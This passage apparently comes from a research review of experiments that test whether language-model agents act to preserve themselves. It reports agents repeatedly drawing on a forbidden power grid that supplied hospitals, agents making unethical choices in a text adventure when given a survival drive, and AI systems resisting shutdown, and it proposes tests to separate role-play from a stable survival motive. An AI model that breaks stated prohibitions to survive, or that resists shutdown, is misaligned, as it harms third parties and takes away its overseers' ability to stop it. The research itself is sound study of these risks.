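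Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, did assign survival as the goal. Four copies of the same model had to last 13 turns, and each lost one unit of power a turn. They could draw on a shared battery or take ten units from a grid. According to the prompt, the grid supplied hospitals and homes, and taking power from it was forbidden. The study included 570 simulations with 11 models.

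Qwen-2.5-72B used the forbidden grid an average of 31.3 times per simulation when power was scarce and 19.7 times when it was plentiful, although in the plentiful condition every agent began with enough power to last the whole game. Need can explain at most the 11.6 extra uses under scarcity. The rest looks more like a game player's habit of picking up every resource in reach. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never used the grid, even when power was scarce. Mohammadi and Yavari report that the models that behaved ethically survived only about half the time, though all the agents could have survived by sharing.

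The researchers then gave an artificial sense of guilt to two of the models that most often used the forbidden grid. A variable rose each time an agent used the grid, and above a threshold the program added a sentence to the prompt saying that the agent felt guilty and wanted to make amends. Under scarcity, Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate of forbidden use fell from 69% to 15%. Mohammadi and Yavari say this works far better than putting the same moral message in the prompt from the start. That was true of Qwen under scarcity, which used the grid 6.9 times with guilt and 20.8 times with the message. For Gemini, the two methods were almost equal under scarcity (8.2 uses with guilt, 8.5 with the message), and the message did better when power was plentiful (4.8 with guilt, 2.7 with the message). The guilt was also part of the surrounding program, so it resembles the rover's hand-written drive more than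 anything the model acquired in training.

Waldner and Miikkulainen (2025), in *The Odyssey of the Fittest*, built a drive for self-preservation into three agents, one of them based on GPT-4o, and had them play a text adventure. As the danger increased, the agents made more unethical choices. Like Mohammadi and Yavari's simulations, this is evidence about what happens when someone gives an agent the goal of surviving, not evidence that a model already has that goal.

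### Role, task or motive?

The behaviour in these experiments could have three causes. The model may be role-playing, producing what a character in that situation would probably do. It may be protecting itself because its task requires it. Or it may have a stable motive to survive, in which case it would seek survival in many situations, whatever the story or task, and give it up only for something that matters more.

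A single experiment can rarely separate them, but changes to an experiment can:

| Change | If it is role-play | If it is task-following | If it is a stable motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the payoffs but remove words such as "die" and "pain" | Self-protection weakens | No change | No change, once the agent has learned the payoffs |
| Ask the model to play someone who doesn't mind dying | Self-protection weakens | No change | Some self-protection remains |
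| Let another copy finish the task equally well | No change | Self-protection stops | Self-protection continues |
| Raise the price of survival in several different stories | The price it will pay depends on the story | It pays up to what the task is worth | It pays a similar price in each story |

Researchers have tried some of these. *Beyond Mimicry* comes close to the first, and Tagliabue and colleagues also used buttons without descriptions, so a model could learn what each button did only by pressing it. The "game" sentence is a weak form of the second. *Survival Games* (2025) used a stronger form. A model controlled a robot living with two simulated humans, and the prompt told it either to keep everyone alive or to put its own survival first. The study ran each combination of model and prompt only three times. Mohammadi and Yavari cite it as showing that prompts easily change how models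 behave in such a world, which fits role-play or task-following better than a stable motive.

Neither Masumori and Ikegami nor Mohammadi and Yavari tried the third change, although it would be the most useful for interpreting resistance to being stopped. Masumori and Ikegami mention reports of AI systems resisting shutdown, which a system might do only because its task is unfinished. If a model stopped resisting once it knew that another copy would complete the work, we would not need to suppose that it feared anything. The resistance would still be a problem for developers, because most tasks are unfinished when someone wants to interrupt them.

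The distinction between role-play and motive is also less sharp than the table suggests. Developers train a model to play much the same character, a helpful assistant, in nearly every conversation. If that character had learned to value its own continuation, the model would behave across many stories and tasks as if it had a stable motive, in every row of the table except the second. Someone could remove the motive by asking the model to play a different character, which nobody can do with a blackbird's hunger, but a model working alone on a long task would usually have no one there to ask.
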